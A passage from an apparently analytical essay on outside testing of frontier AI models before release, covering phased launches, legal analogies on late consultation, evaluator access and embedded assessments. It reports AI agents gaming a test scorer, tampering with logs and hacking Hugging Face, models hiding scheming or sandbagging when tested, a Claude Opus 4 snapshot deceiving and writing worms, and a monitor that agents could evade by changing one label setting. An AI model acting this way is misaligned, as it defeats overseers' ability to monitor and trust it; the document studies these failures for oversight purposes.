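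Google has since followed much the same sequence without any public dispute. According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon, a much more capable model, which it limited at first to trusted cyber defenders while also giving the US government early access. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that wider release would come only after Google had finished testing with US agencies and a small group of partners. Paying API customers and subscribers to the most expensive consumer plan would be next, but Google confirmed no date for general release, according to Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*.

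Google's plan closely resembles the procedure in the June order, giving the government and trusted partners access before the public. Those who see an unwritten licence can argue that Google had learned from what happened to its competitors over the summer and did not wait for officials to ask. Google presents the phased release as its own safety decision. That is plausible, because Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected institutions in April, two months before Trump signed the order.

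Argon is therefore weaker evidence than GPT-5.6, because OpenAI publicly said that the government's request was the reason for GPT-5.6's limited preview. Argon has no announced release date, so if officials asked Google to hold it back for another month, the public would not see a missed date.

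## When a finding can still reopen a release decision

Google can postpone the general release of Gemini 4 Argon without breaking a public promise. A developer that has promised customers a model next Tuesday would find it harder to delay. It may fully believe a reviewer's warning and still decide that acting on it would be too disruptive, even though acting on the same warning two months earlier might have caused very little disruption.

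Developers don't publish the figures they weigh at that point, so the example below uses invented ones. Public authorities face a similar problem when they consult people about plans they have more or less settled, and their record is easier to study. Courts have ruled on when a consultation comes too late, and political scientists have tried to measure whether people who speak up early get what they want.

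### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that 2% of near-final models have a serious flaw. A reviewer's test catches 70% of the flawed models, but it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 models, 200 have the flaw and the test flags 140 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 sound models. That makes 630 positive results, of which 140 are correct. In symbols:

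P(flaw | positive result) = (0.02 × 0.70) / (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.22

A positive result raises the probability of a flaw from 2% to about 22%, but the result is still more likely to be a false positive than a true one.

The developer now has to choose between repairing the model and releasing it as it is. Assume that a repair always removes the flaw, that each week of delay costs $50 million, and that releasing a flawed model costs the developer $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers. After a positive result, the model has about a 22% chance of being flawed, so a repair saves $111 million on average. A one-week repair is therefore worth making, but a four-week repair would cost $200 million in delay, so a developer that counts only its own costs will release the model.

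Now suppose that regulators can suspend a flawed product, as the US government in effect did with Fable 5, and that this raises the developer's loss to $2 billion. The expected saving becomes about $444 million, which covers the cost of the four-week delay. If the test instead comes early enough for engineers to make the same repair during the other launch preparations, the release date doesn't move. The repair then has no delay cost and is worth making even without a regulator.

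| Loss from a flawed release | Delay caused by the repair | Cost of the delay | Expected saving from the repair | Cheaper choice after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500m | One week | $50m | $111m | Repair |
| $500m | Four weeks | $200m | $111m | Release |
| $2bn | Four weeks | $200m | $444m | Repair |
| $500m | None, because the test came early | $0 | $111m | Repair |

Without the test, the developer would release the model in every case. It would have no known flaw to repair, and the expected loss from releasing would be $10 million, or $40 million if regulators could suspend the product. Even one week of precautionary delay costs more than either amount. The developer would also release the model after a negative result, because that result lowers the probability of a flaw to about 0.6%.

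The test can therefore change the release only if it comes back positive and the repair is quick enough. The developer will accept a delay of just over two weeks if the loss is $500 million, and almost nine weeks if it is $2 billion. In the second row of the table, the developer would release the model whatever the result, so the test is worthless to it.

Reducing false alarms could also make that test useful, as could running it earlier or raising the penalty. If the reviewer could cut false alarms from 5% of sound models to 2%, a positive result would mean a 42% chance of a flaw, just enough to justify the four-week repair. A quick second test to confirm the first might achieve this, but it would take time too, and most reviewers get only a few days or weeks with a model.

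The example's most important omission is harm to people other than the developer. A flaw that costs the company $500 million could cost other people far more without changing the company's calculation. In the example, the repair is also certain to work, whereas UK AISI could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed GPT-5.5's safeguards. Finally, the developer has only two options in the example, but a real one could also release the model to a few customers, switch off the faulty feature, or launch and patch the flaw later, all of which cost less than a long delay.

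Some weeks of delay also hurt a company more than others. Postponing a launch that nobody outside the company has heard of may do almost no harm, while the first week after a missed public date could do the most. When testing happens late, repairs are more likely to delay the launch, and each week of delay does more harm.

Finally, nobody knows the real probabilities. A team that has prepared a launch for months will tend to suspect a false alarm, and in this example that suspicion would be right 78% of the time. For the worst dangers, which could cost more than any company could pay, comparing average losses is probably the wrong method.

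### When the law considers consultation too late

English courts judge public consultations by the four Gunning principles. These come from a 1985 case in which a judge quashed the London borough of Brent's decision to close two schools. An authority must consult while its proposals are still at a "formative stage", give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously consider the responses when it decides. Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014) explains the formative stage as early enough to influence the outcome. Challengers allege failure on this point more often than any other unfairness, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Backing just one horse in a consultation process can be unfair* (2014).

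The UK Supreme Court endorsed the four requirements in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Central government had abolished a national benefit that reduced poorer households' council tax, told local authorities to design their own schemes, and cut the funding by about 10%. Haringey planned to pass the whole shortfall on to working-age claimants. Parliament required it to consult first, so it delivered a consultation document to about 36,000 households.

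The consultation document asked whether all these claimants should bear the cut equally or whether the council should spare some groups. It did not mention that Haringey could instead raise council tax, cut services or draw on its reserves of £76.8 million, although 58% of English local authorities found at least part of the money in ways like these. The court held the consultation unlawful because Haringey had presented the main decision as already made and asked only how to divide the cut.

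Haringey's consultation did change the scheme, though. Partly because of the responses, the council exempted disabled people as well as pensioners from the cut, but its main decision stayed the same. Critics of early access say AI reviewers are in a similar position because they can improve the safeguards, but the developer doesn't ask them whether or when to launch.

English law allows an authority to consult on a plan it already prefers. In *Moseley*, the Supreme Court cited an earlier case in which Gateshead had lawfully done this with its plan for sixth-form colleges, since it had made clear what the other options were. Lord Reed, one of the judges, noted that there is no general common-law duty to consult. The duty usually comes from a statute, or from an earlier promise or practice that gave people good reason to expect a consultation.

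A claimant can also win a case too late for it to help. The court declared that Haringey had acted unlawfully but refused to order a new consultation on a scheme that would by then have run for two years.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public involvement in environmental decisions, has a stricter rule on timing. Article 6(4) requires governments to provide for early participation "when all options are open". It covers permits for projects such as power stations and large chemical plants, and on a natural reading the open options include refusing the permit. If officials had already ruled out not building, but the proposal could still change in important ways, a consultation could meet the first Gunning requirement but would breach Article 6(4).

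A developer would be in a similar position if it let UK AISI attack its safeguards while engineers could still rebuild them, but had already fixed the launch date. The consultation would come early enough to affect the safeguards but too late to affect the date. Neither rule applies to a private company's product launch, but the comparison explains why two people can disagree about whether the same test came in time.

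### A promise made before the assessment

In American environmental law, courts look for the moment at which an agency commits itself. *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court decision from the Ninth Circuit, concerned the Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington state. The tribe wanted to resume hunting gray whales after a break of about seventy years. It needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission, and in March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to propose one.

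NOAA began assessing the environmental effects only after opponents of the hunt complained in June 1997. On 13 October it signed a second agreement with the tribe. Four days later it published the final assessment, which found no significant impact. The commission's annual meeting began the next day.

The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to take a "hard look" at environmental consequences but doesn't dictate what they decide afterwards. The court's precedents required the assessment to come before any "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". Two of the three judges held that NOAA had made such a commitment when it signed the first agreement. If the assessment had revealed serious harm, the agency might have had to break its contract. The majority thought it "highly likely" that this risk had slanted the assessment in favour of the hunt. It ordered NOAA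 to suspend the agreement and start the assessment again.

Officials may develop a proposal and name their preferred option before they assess it, and the majority did not say otherwise. NOAA's mistake was to make a firm promise when it could have made one conditional on the result of the assessment.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld accepted the legal test but disagreed about when the commitment had occurred. He thought nothing was irreversible until the government approved the hunt through regulations, because officials could still change their minds, even if the Makah would have felt betrayed. He also objected that the majority had found no error in the assessment itself. He thought it wasteful to pay for an assessment before anybody knew whether the commission would allow the hunt. He warned that agencies would respond to the ruling by keeping their preferences out of the written record and choosing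 report-writers who already shared them.

The two opinions differ on when a review comes too late, and people disagree about the same question for frontier AI. Under Kleinfeld's reasoning, a test in the week before launch is early enough if an executive can still cancel the launch. The majority would look at the contracts the company had already signed with its customers. The worked example supports the majority's approach, because a commitment can make a change too expensive even when it is still legally possible. But Kleinfeld's argument about waste also applies to AI, because a reviewer who tests a model months before launch may spend scarce staff time on a version that the developer later retrains or abandons.

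The two approaches differ less for open-weight models. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so even Kleinfeld's test would require an assessment first.

Making a decision-maker start over doesn't guarantee a more careful review. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Makah Tribal Whale Hunt Chronology*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against the government again in December 2002, this time because it should have prepared a full environmental impact statement instead of a shorter assessment. The courts could make NOAA repeat the procedure and stop the hunt in the meantime, but a reviewer who thinks a developer has rushed its tests can't make the developer repeat them or hold the release.

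### Early and late influence on American regulations

Court cases show what late consultation looks like, but not how often early advice makes a difference. Research on American federal regulations partly answers that question. An agency usually drafts a rule in private, publishes the proposal, accepts written comments from anyone, and issues the final rule. Sometimes it first publishes an advance notice, which describes the problem and asks for comments before a proposal exists. Researchers can use these notices to find out who took part early and what they wanted.

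In *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development*, Naughton, Schmid and colleagues (2009) examined 36 Department of Transportation rules of this kind, with almost 500 early comments, and interviewed agency officials. They concluded that early commenters strongly influenced what the agencies later proposed and helped to stop rules they didn't want.

Yackee, one of the co-authors, then studied private contact in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012). She examined 19 transport rules that began with an advance notice in 1999 or later and that the agencies finished or withdrew between 2002 and 2005. Her team sampled 230 of the 619 early comments and recorded whether each writer wanted more regulation than the notice suggested, less, or about the same. They then compared the notice with the proposed rule, or with the withdrawal notice if the agency had withdrawn the rule,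 and recorded which way the agency had moved.

The team also telephoned the commenters, and 133 agreed to take part. Of the 126 who answered the relevant question, 49 said they had communicated with officials about the rule outside their written comment, mostly face to face. After adjusting for involvement by Congress and the White House budget office, Yackee estimated that a commenter with such private contact had an 82% chance of seeing the rule move in the desired direction, compared with 58% for a commenter without it. The difference remained when she controlled for other forms of lobbying, the commenter's age and education, and the importance and complexity of the rule.

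Private contact appeared to matter more for blocking rules than for shaping them. It was associated with a chance of success about 41 percentage points higher on rules that agencies withdrew and 18 points higher on rules they completed. But the first figure is based on only 41 people and seven rules, and Yackee treats both figures as only suggestive.

These results have several weaknesses as evidence for early influence:

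- The two studies probably share much of their data. Yackee mentions 17 older rules in the same project, which with her 19 make 36, the number in the earlier study.
- Rules with an advance notice are unusual. Agencies may issue the notice because they want outside advice, and Congress ordered it for six of the 19 rules.
- Officials may have talked most to people whose views they already shared. In that case agreement would have led to the contact, and the contact may have changed little.
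- The measure is coarse. A commenter who wanted less regulation counts as successful if the agency regulated less, whatever the reason and however small the change.

Yackee's data all come from the period before publication, so she also did not compare early with late influence. The 24-point gap is between early commenters who spoke privately with officials and early commenters who didn't.

The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* covers the later stage, looking at comments on politically prominent rules after agencies had published their proposals. Agencies agreed with 54% of the comments that asked for clarification, but with fewer than 40% of those that asked for a substantive change. Requests for more regulation and for less succeeded at broadly similar rates. These figures aren't comparable with Yackee's 82%, because agreeing to a particular request is a much harder test than moving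 in the same general direction. But they fit the view that the wording of a published plan is easier to change than its substance.

Before an agency publishes a proposed rule, officials are still collecting facts and writing the text, and they can talk repeatedly with an outsider who has useful data. *Inside the Black Box*, a study of how agencies develop proposals, suggests that this informality makes it easier for opposing interests to adjust to one another, and that adjustment may become harder in the comment period. By then, agencies also have a legal reason to avoid large changes, since courts often object if a final rule goes beyond the scope of the published proposal.

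Late comments can still matter. In *Deliberative Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2025) studied 125 rules in three policy areas from the early 1980s to 2009 and found that agencies took attentive participants seriously. Their findings count against the claim that officials have already chosen the outcome and public comment is mostly for show.

The clearest late changes come from a reviewer with more authority than a member of the public. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) points out that American law gives people a right to take part in rulemaking but no right to influence it. However, agencies must send their significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, an office close to the president, before issuing them, and they usually make the changes it suggests. The review reports that, among rules that attracted lobbying at this final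 stage between 2005 and 2011, the content changed by 18% on average. That figure measures how much changed and is limited evidence of whether the changes were important or wise, but it shows that a document can change considerably just before publication if the person asking is hard to refuse.

All this research describes American government as it worked some years ago. The Department of Transportation has since issued new rulemaking procedures, published in the Federal Register as *Administrative Rulemaking Guidance and Enforcement Procedures* (2026). Most commenters supported the draft, though some feared that it would delay safety rules. The department replied that safety was its first priority and that the procedures would not compromise it, and adopted them as proposed.

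### What carries over to a developer

Launching a model differs from writing an agency rule in ways that weaken the comparison. Nobody can sue a developer for consulting UK AISI after it has already decided. The developer doesn't have to explain why it rejected a reviewer's advice. No court will object if the released model differs from the one announced, so late changes should be easier for a developer than for an agency. A developer can also patch a model the day after launch, while an agency generally has to restart the procedure to correct a rule.

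Most of the people in Yackee's study spoke for interest groups that wanted a rule to be stricter or looser, whereas an AI reviewer usually reports a fault that the developer can reproduce. Engineers probably have less reason to resist such a report than officials have to resist a lobbyist. The American studies may therefore understate how much a late technical finding can achieve, at least when the repair is quick.

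The value of two-way conversation probably carries over to model reviews. In Yackee's survey, people who had private contact with officials were also much more likely to supply data, scientific studies and suggested wording. UK AISI's weekly meetings with OpenAI during the work on ChatGPT Agent were a similar kind of contact. A reviewer who sends one report at the end is more like a member of the public commenting on a published rule.

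Outside promises should affect developers too, because the effect depends on incentives, not on anything specific to government. NOAA's agreement with the Makah made an unwelcome assessment harder to accept, and a signed contract to deliver a model by a certain date would do the same to an unwelcome test result. A developer could also use the remedy the court suggested, by making delivery under its contracts depend on the outcome of outside tests, or by announcing a season for the launch instead of a day. Customers would lose some certainty and might ask for a discount. But in the worked example, each week of delay would then cost less than $50 million, and at $25 million a week even the four-week repair would be worth making for the developer.

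## Whether reviewers can find what the decision depends on

A developer that makes its contracts depend on outside tests relies on the testers to find the faults that matter, and it still has to believe their findings. Many accurate findings would not affect a release decision. For example, if a developer has already built safeguards on the assumption that its model can help a skilled hacker, a reviewer who confirms that ability gives executives no reason to change their plans, but one who shows that the safeguards fail does. The reviewer also needs evidence that the company's engineers can't easily explain away, because a team about to launch will look hard for mistakes in the test.

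In the invented example of 10,000 models, the reviewer's test caught 70% of the flawed models and raised a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. A reviewer with more access to the models should be able to catch more of the flawed ones and raise fewer false alarms.

### Levels of access

In their survey of evaluators' access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Black-box access:** reviewers send the model requests and read its answers, and the developer tells them little else.
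- **Grey-box access:** reviewers can also train the model further on their own data, see the probability it gives each possible next word, and read a detailed description of the developer's own tests.
- **White-box access:** reviewers can inspect and alter the model's internal computations and read the developer's full test reports.

Even the black-box level, as they define it, gives reviewers more access than customers get. Reviewers can use a helpful-only version of the model, switch off the classifiers and read the model's written reasoning. The table below lists these kinds of access separately because each removes a different error. It also lists access to staff and live systems, which reviewers get mainly in embedded assessments.

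| What the reviewer can use | What it can establish | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model with its safeguards | That a particular attack works | A refusal may hide a dangerous ability |
| A version without safeguards | A minimum level of ability | Better tools or more attempts might draw out more |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether a failure looks like inability, refusal or suspicion of a test | The model may not write down what drives its behaviour |
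| Word probabilities and further training | What someone who retrains the model might achieve | An attacker may have more time and better data |
| Internal computations and full test reports | Hidden abilities, and whether the developer's tests support its claims | Outsiders have not tried these methods on closed models |
| Staff and live systems | Whether safeguards work in daily use | Staff may hold back, and reviewers can examine only part of the company |

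A helpful-only version removes the most obvious error, but the result still depends on the reviewer's skill, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible requests. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on particular inputs. Charnock and colleagues think some backdoors would be very hard to find even with the whole training set. A developer therefore can't always make up for shallow access to the model by providing more documents.

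Written reasoning can show that a model deliberately withheld an answer it could have given, but it is a less dependable guide to the model's aims. Apollo Research has warned that scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing something else, can increase during training and then become hidden. The model may stop writing the plan down or learn to phrase it innocently. A reviewer who gets only the final version would see nothing wrong, while one with saved versions from earlier in training might notice signs of scheming increase and then disappear.

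Developers can share their own test results in more or less detail. OpenAI once gave METR a simple statement that METR's findings did not contradict its internal ones. That is some reassurance, but two teams that use similarly weak tests will also agree. With full reports and transcripts, METR could have checked whether a low score came from limited ability or from a poor test. Lawyers may resist sharing that much for fear that a court will order the developer to produce those documents, as a US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach.

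The evidence for white-box access comes mainly from open models, where attacks on the internal computations have uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary questioning missed. These methods would probably help with closed models too, but it is unclear how much. Charnock and colleagues are more confident about grey-box access, which they say developers could offer today without significant security risks.

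### The security price of deeper access

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined those risks for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They held three workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists, and Google supported the project. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to the harm that a thief, a saboteur or a careless reviewer could do. A "high" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows some of their ratings.

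| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

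Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They consider changing the model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, since someone who can do it could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. They consider sending requests and reading evaluation results the least risky, although they still rate the risk that someone sending requests gets past safeguards as "high". Reviewers who test safeguards are supposed to get past them, so the danger in their case is that a successful attack leaks before the developer has fixed the weakness.

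In their most relevant example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the complete model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most of their other examples don't involve evaluators, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

Meta had let copies of its model leave its servers, which most deep testing doesn't require. Reviewers can run grey-box tests and some white-box ones through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Training a sealed-off copy can't damage the version customers will use. Hurel and colleagues also recommend logins that expire automatically, because stolen or forgotten accounts make most of the other dangers worse.

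Developers can reduce the risk further by having reviewers work in the developer's offices, on company laptops, with no copies leaving the building. Reviewers may still overhear things they were not meant to know, and they may later work for a competitor. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest a waiting period before a reviewer can join a rival. They add that a reviewer under strict terms could be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to move to a competitor at once.

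### Why a clean result is weak evidence

A test can mislead even a reviewer who has excellent access. OpenAI lists several causes in its playbook for outside evaluators. A model will score above its real ability if the questions were in its training data, and some tasks are impossible because a required file is missing.

Cheating also inflates scores. METR had to read transcripts to discover that shortcuts had roughly doubled its first estimate for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's agents went much further in July 2026, during the internal testing in which they broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked throughout a test called ExploitGym. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper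 with logs. Their scores would have been a poor measure of how well they could do the assigned tasks, although the Hugging Face break-in had already shown that they could hack.

A model that suspects a test may look safer than it is. When Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, Apollo found at least moderate signs of suspicion in about half the samples, but in none of the comparison samples. The model's correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave if it suspected nothing. Training can make this worse. During one stage of training, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, went from writing about being evaluated in 2% of samples to doing so in more than 20%.

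Developers' own tests can also miss serious problems. Anthropic ran its automated alignment tests, which check for signs that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, on a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, the tests did not detect severe misalignment, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A reviewer who had run only those tests would have reported no severe misalignment.

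The value of a clean result depends on how many flawed models the test catches. Call that share *s*, and call the share of sound models that set off a false alarm *f*. Then:

odds of a flaw after a clean result = odds before the test × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Suppose a test catches 70% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones (both figures are invented). A clean result then multiplies the odds of a serious flaw by about 0.32. If flawed models recognise the test and hide the problem half the time, the test catches only 35% of them and the multiplier rises to about 0.68. For a new model that is much more capable than earlier ones, suppose the chance of a serious flaw is 20% before testing. A clean result lowers this to about 7% if models never hide the flaw, but only to about 15% if they hide it half the time.

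Nobody knows *s* for the dangers that matter most. Researchers can estimate it by running the test on models they already know to be flawed, such as Hacker-Opus, and counting how many it catches. But a future model may hide its flaws in ways that these models don't.

Tests of ability have a similar limit. OpenAI says evaluators should present a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the budget runs out, as happened in UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks. It also suggests reporting the cost per success where possible, because a low success rate can be falsely reassuring. For example, a hypothetical attack that works once in 50 attempts at $10 each costs $500 per success, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

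A reviewer who has broken a safeguard is in a stronger position, since the developer can repeat the attack and see it work. Outside testing is therefore better at giving a developer reasons to repair or delay a model than at showing that it is safe to release. Charnock and colleagues observe, however, that developers increasingly use outside testing to persuade governments and others that a model is safe enough to deploy.

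### Two assessments inside the companies

Some dangers depend on more than the model. Many developers now use AI agents for their own research and programming, and whether anyone would notice an agent misbehaving depends on the company's software, permissions and staff. A reviewer who has only the model can't test whether the company would notice. Charnock, Williams and colleagues count two embedded assessments in 2026 that tried to test this, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

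The assessment at Anthropic was a trial. METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how one METR employee, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its internal agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer his questions, and he found several new vulnerabilities.

One of the vulnerabilities shows why Rein needed to be there. The monitoring covered only activity that Anthropic's software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding agent. An agent could avoid the monitor by changing a single setting that controlled the label. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Rein also found that calls to subagents, helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, were not monitored. Anthropic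 fixed that bug in less than 24 hours, and it had patched some of the other vulnerabilities by the time METR published its account in March.

METR concluded that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The exercise therefore improved Anthropic's monitoring but gave the company no strong reason to reconsider the model. It was also small, with one person examining part of the system, and METR had only tentative plans to return.

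METR used the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a wider study of several developers. The report concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. That finding is relevant to whether and how a company should use a model internally, which it often decides well before the public launch.

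The assessment at OpenAI followed the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and when OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI then invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out their findings in a full report with the same title as Greenblatt's summary.

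About 1,200 agents, meant to work in separate sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), had been using an unauthorised message board. The Decoder had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. According to the investigators, another main motive was to understand how the scoring program worked. If they are right, a developer cannot remove the incentive for this kind of attack just by hiding the answers more carefully.

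The investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and OpenAI defined the period that counted as the incident. There was so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice to address gaps in the data, for a total of six days on site.

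It is harder to say what OpenAI changed because of the investigation. The company said the attack had temporarily slowed its model development and caused great cost and delay to its research, but it would probably have had to respond to the attack even if no outsiders had come. The Anthropic exercise is better evidence that embedded reviewers can prompt repairs, because Rein found flaws that Anthropic then fixed.

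### Who has to answer a finding

Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, want to turn these short visits into a permanent arrangement. (Rein commented on their paper.) They set out seven choices that developers and reviewers have to make:

- **Subject:** reviewers should at least examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned.
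- **Information:** reviewers should have the same access as employees who do similar work, including systems, documents and staff, and the company should give a reason whenever it refuses a request.
- **Duration:** reviewers should be present continuously, because a company's models and safeguards change too quickly for occasional visits.
- **Timing:** serious incidents and major changes should lead to extra investigations. Where a continuous presence isn't yet possible, reviewers should come at regular intervals.
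- **Terms:** both sides should agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection.
- **Disclosure:** reviewers should publish a detailed report at least every three months.
- **Escalation:** a named person should have to deal with the findings, and there should be somewhere to take them if that person doesn't.

Other industries have resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every plant, and the main federal banking regulator keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Those inspectors work for public authorities with legal powers, while a developer invites METR and can choose not to invite it again.

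A permanent presence would also help with late testing. Reviewers would already be on site when the company began to plan a launch, and could raise a fault before it had promised anyone a date. They could attend deployment meetings and compare them with the written procedure. That might finally provide evidence of what a developer intended before an outsider objected. But the paper concentrates on the internal use of AI and leaves aside tests of the final model before release, because these usually need much less access. Reviews of internal use and pre-release tests also compete for the same few qualified people.

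Whether a finding changes anything depends most on escalation. METR's public report on the Anthropic exercise describes no formal procedure to follow if the company declines to fix a flaw. Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings, but another developer, or Anthropic with a launch two days away, might not.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend sending every finding to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for reviewing it and overseeing the response. They also recommend taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the employee might play down bad news or lack the authority to impose an expensive repair. They suggest that, as a later step, reviewers could take the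 worst cases to a government body if the company's own procedures had failed, but concede that this may be difficult to arrange while the assessments are voluntary.

The developer would also have to publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it rejects the others. Most safety frameworks commit developers to much less. The developer could no longer quietly ignore a finding, but it could still reject one, just as an English council can reject consultation responses after conscientiously considering them.

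The proposal doesn't define how serious a concern must be before it goes to the board, and it doesn't require the developer to hold a release while a concern is unresolved. A reviewer who found a serious fault two days before launch could follow every step correctly and still see the model released before the board met. Requiring the accountable employee to reply in writing before launch would solve part of this problem, and would usually delay the release by only a few days.

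In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside review team ongoing access, with desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not make the same commitment. Charnock, Williams and colleagues wrote their paper after these statements. They were still urging developers to begin, and the only embedded assessments they could describe were Rein's three weeks at Anthropic and the six days at OpenAI.

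## Whether developers would have made the same changes without reviewers

Anthropic fixed a gap in its monitoring of subagents less than 24 hours after METR's David Rein reported it. Its own engineers might have found the gap a week later, or only after an agent had used it. No one can observe what would have happened without Rein, so any estimate of his effect depends on a guess. The same is true of every repair, delay and restriction that has followed an outside review.

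### The problem of attribution

A change that follows a review may have other causes, such as a report from the developer's own staff, a rival's launch that week or a call from an official. It is also easy to underestimate a review's effect, because a developer that prepares well for one leaves the reviewers little to find.

Some arithmetic with invented figures shows how much depends on what the staff would have found by themselves. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which the staff would find 80 before launch and a reviewer finds 70. If finding a fault is no easier for one team when the other has found it, the staff would have found 56 of the reviewer's 70 anyway, and the reviewer adds 14. With *d* for the share that the staff find and *r* for the reviewer's share:

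share that only the reviewer finds = *r* × (1 − *d*) = 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14

The true number could be anything from none to 20. If both teams run the same tests, all of the reviewer's 70 may be among the staff's 80. A reviewer with knowledge that the company lacks, like the nuclear specialists who helped Anthropic build a classifier, might find all 20 that the staff missed. Either way the reviewer files 70 reports, so the number of reports is a poor measure of influence. (A duplicate report can still be useful, since it may persuade executives to take seriously a fault that their own staff had been complaining about.)

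To show that a review changed a release, someone would need four pieces of evidence:

- a dated plan from before the review, setting out what the developer intended to release, when, to whom and with which safeguards
- the reviewer's finding, with a record of whether the staff already knew about it
- the plan after the review
- the developer's reason for the difference.

A developer's stated reason for a change is usually the easiest evidence to get and the least reliable. It could be biased in either direction, because crediting outsiders makes a company look receptive to criticism, while crediting its own staff makes it look competent. A plan dated before the review is better evidence because nobody can adjust it to fit the outcome, but developers rarely publish one. They could instead leave a sealed copy with a third party, along with a list of the faults they already know about. Anthropic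 came close to this when it gave UK AISI and CAISI lists of known vulnerabilities in its classifiers, but it didn't compare those lists with the testers' findings in its published account.

Even together, the four pieces of evidence would not reveal changes that a developer makes because it expects a review. To detect those, researchers would need to study a release that the usual reviewers did not see, and there may have been one in September 2026. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. If Anthropic prepares more carefully when it expects UK AISI to test a model, the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 should be weaker than those on similar models that UK AISI tested.

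The comparison would be rough because American reviewers may have tested Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic may have finished the safeguards before it decided to keep UK AISI out.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Reviewers' advice against deploying a model seldom becomes public. One example concerns Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

Anthropic had hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot, a version saved partway through training, for sabotage and deception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reproduces Apollo's summary, which reports that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. In some tests it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed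 in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but still advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Anthropic agreed that the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 was "highly concerning". It said most of the behaviour occurred because the snapshot readily followed harmful system prompts (standing instructions that a customer's software gives a model at the start of a conversation). Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts telling the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant.

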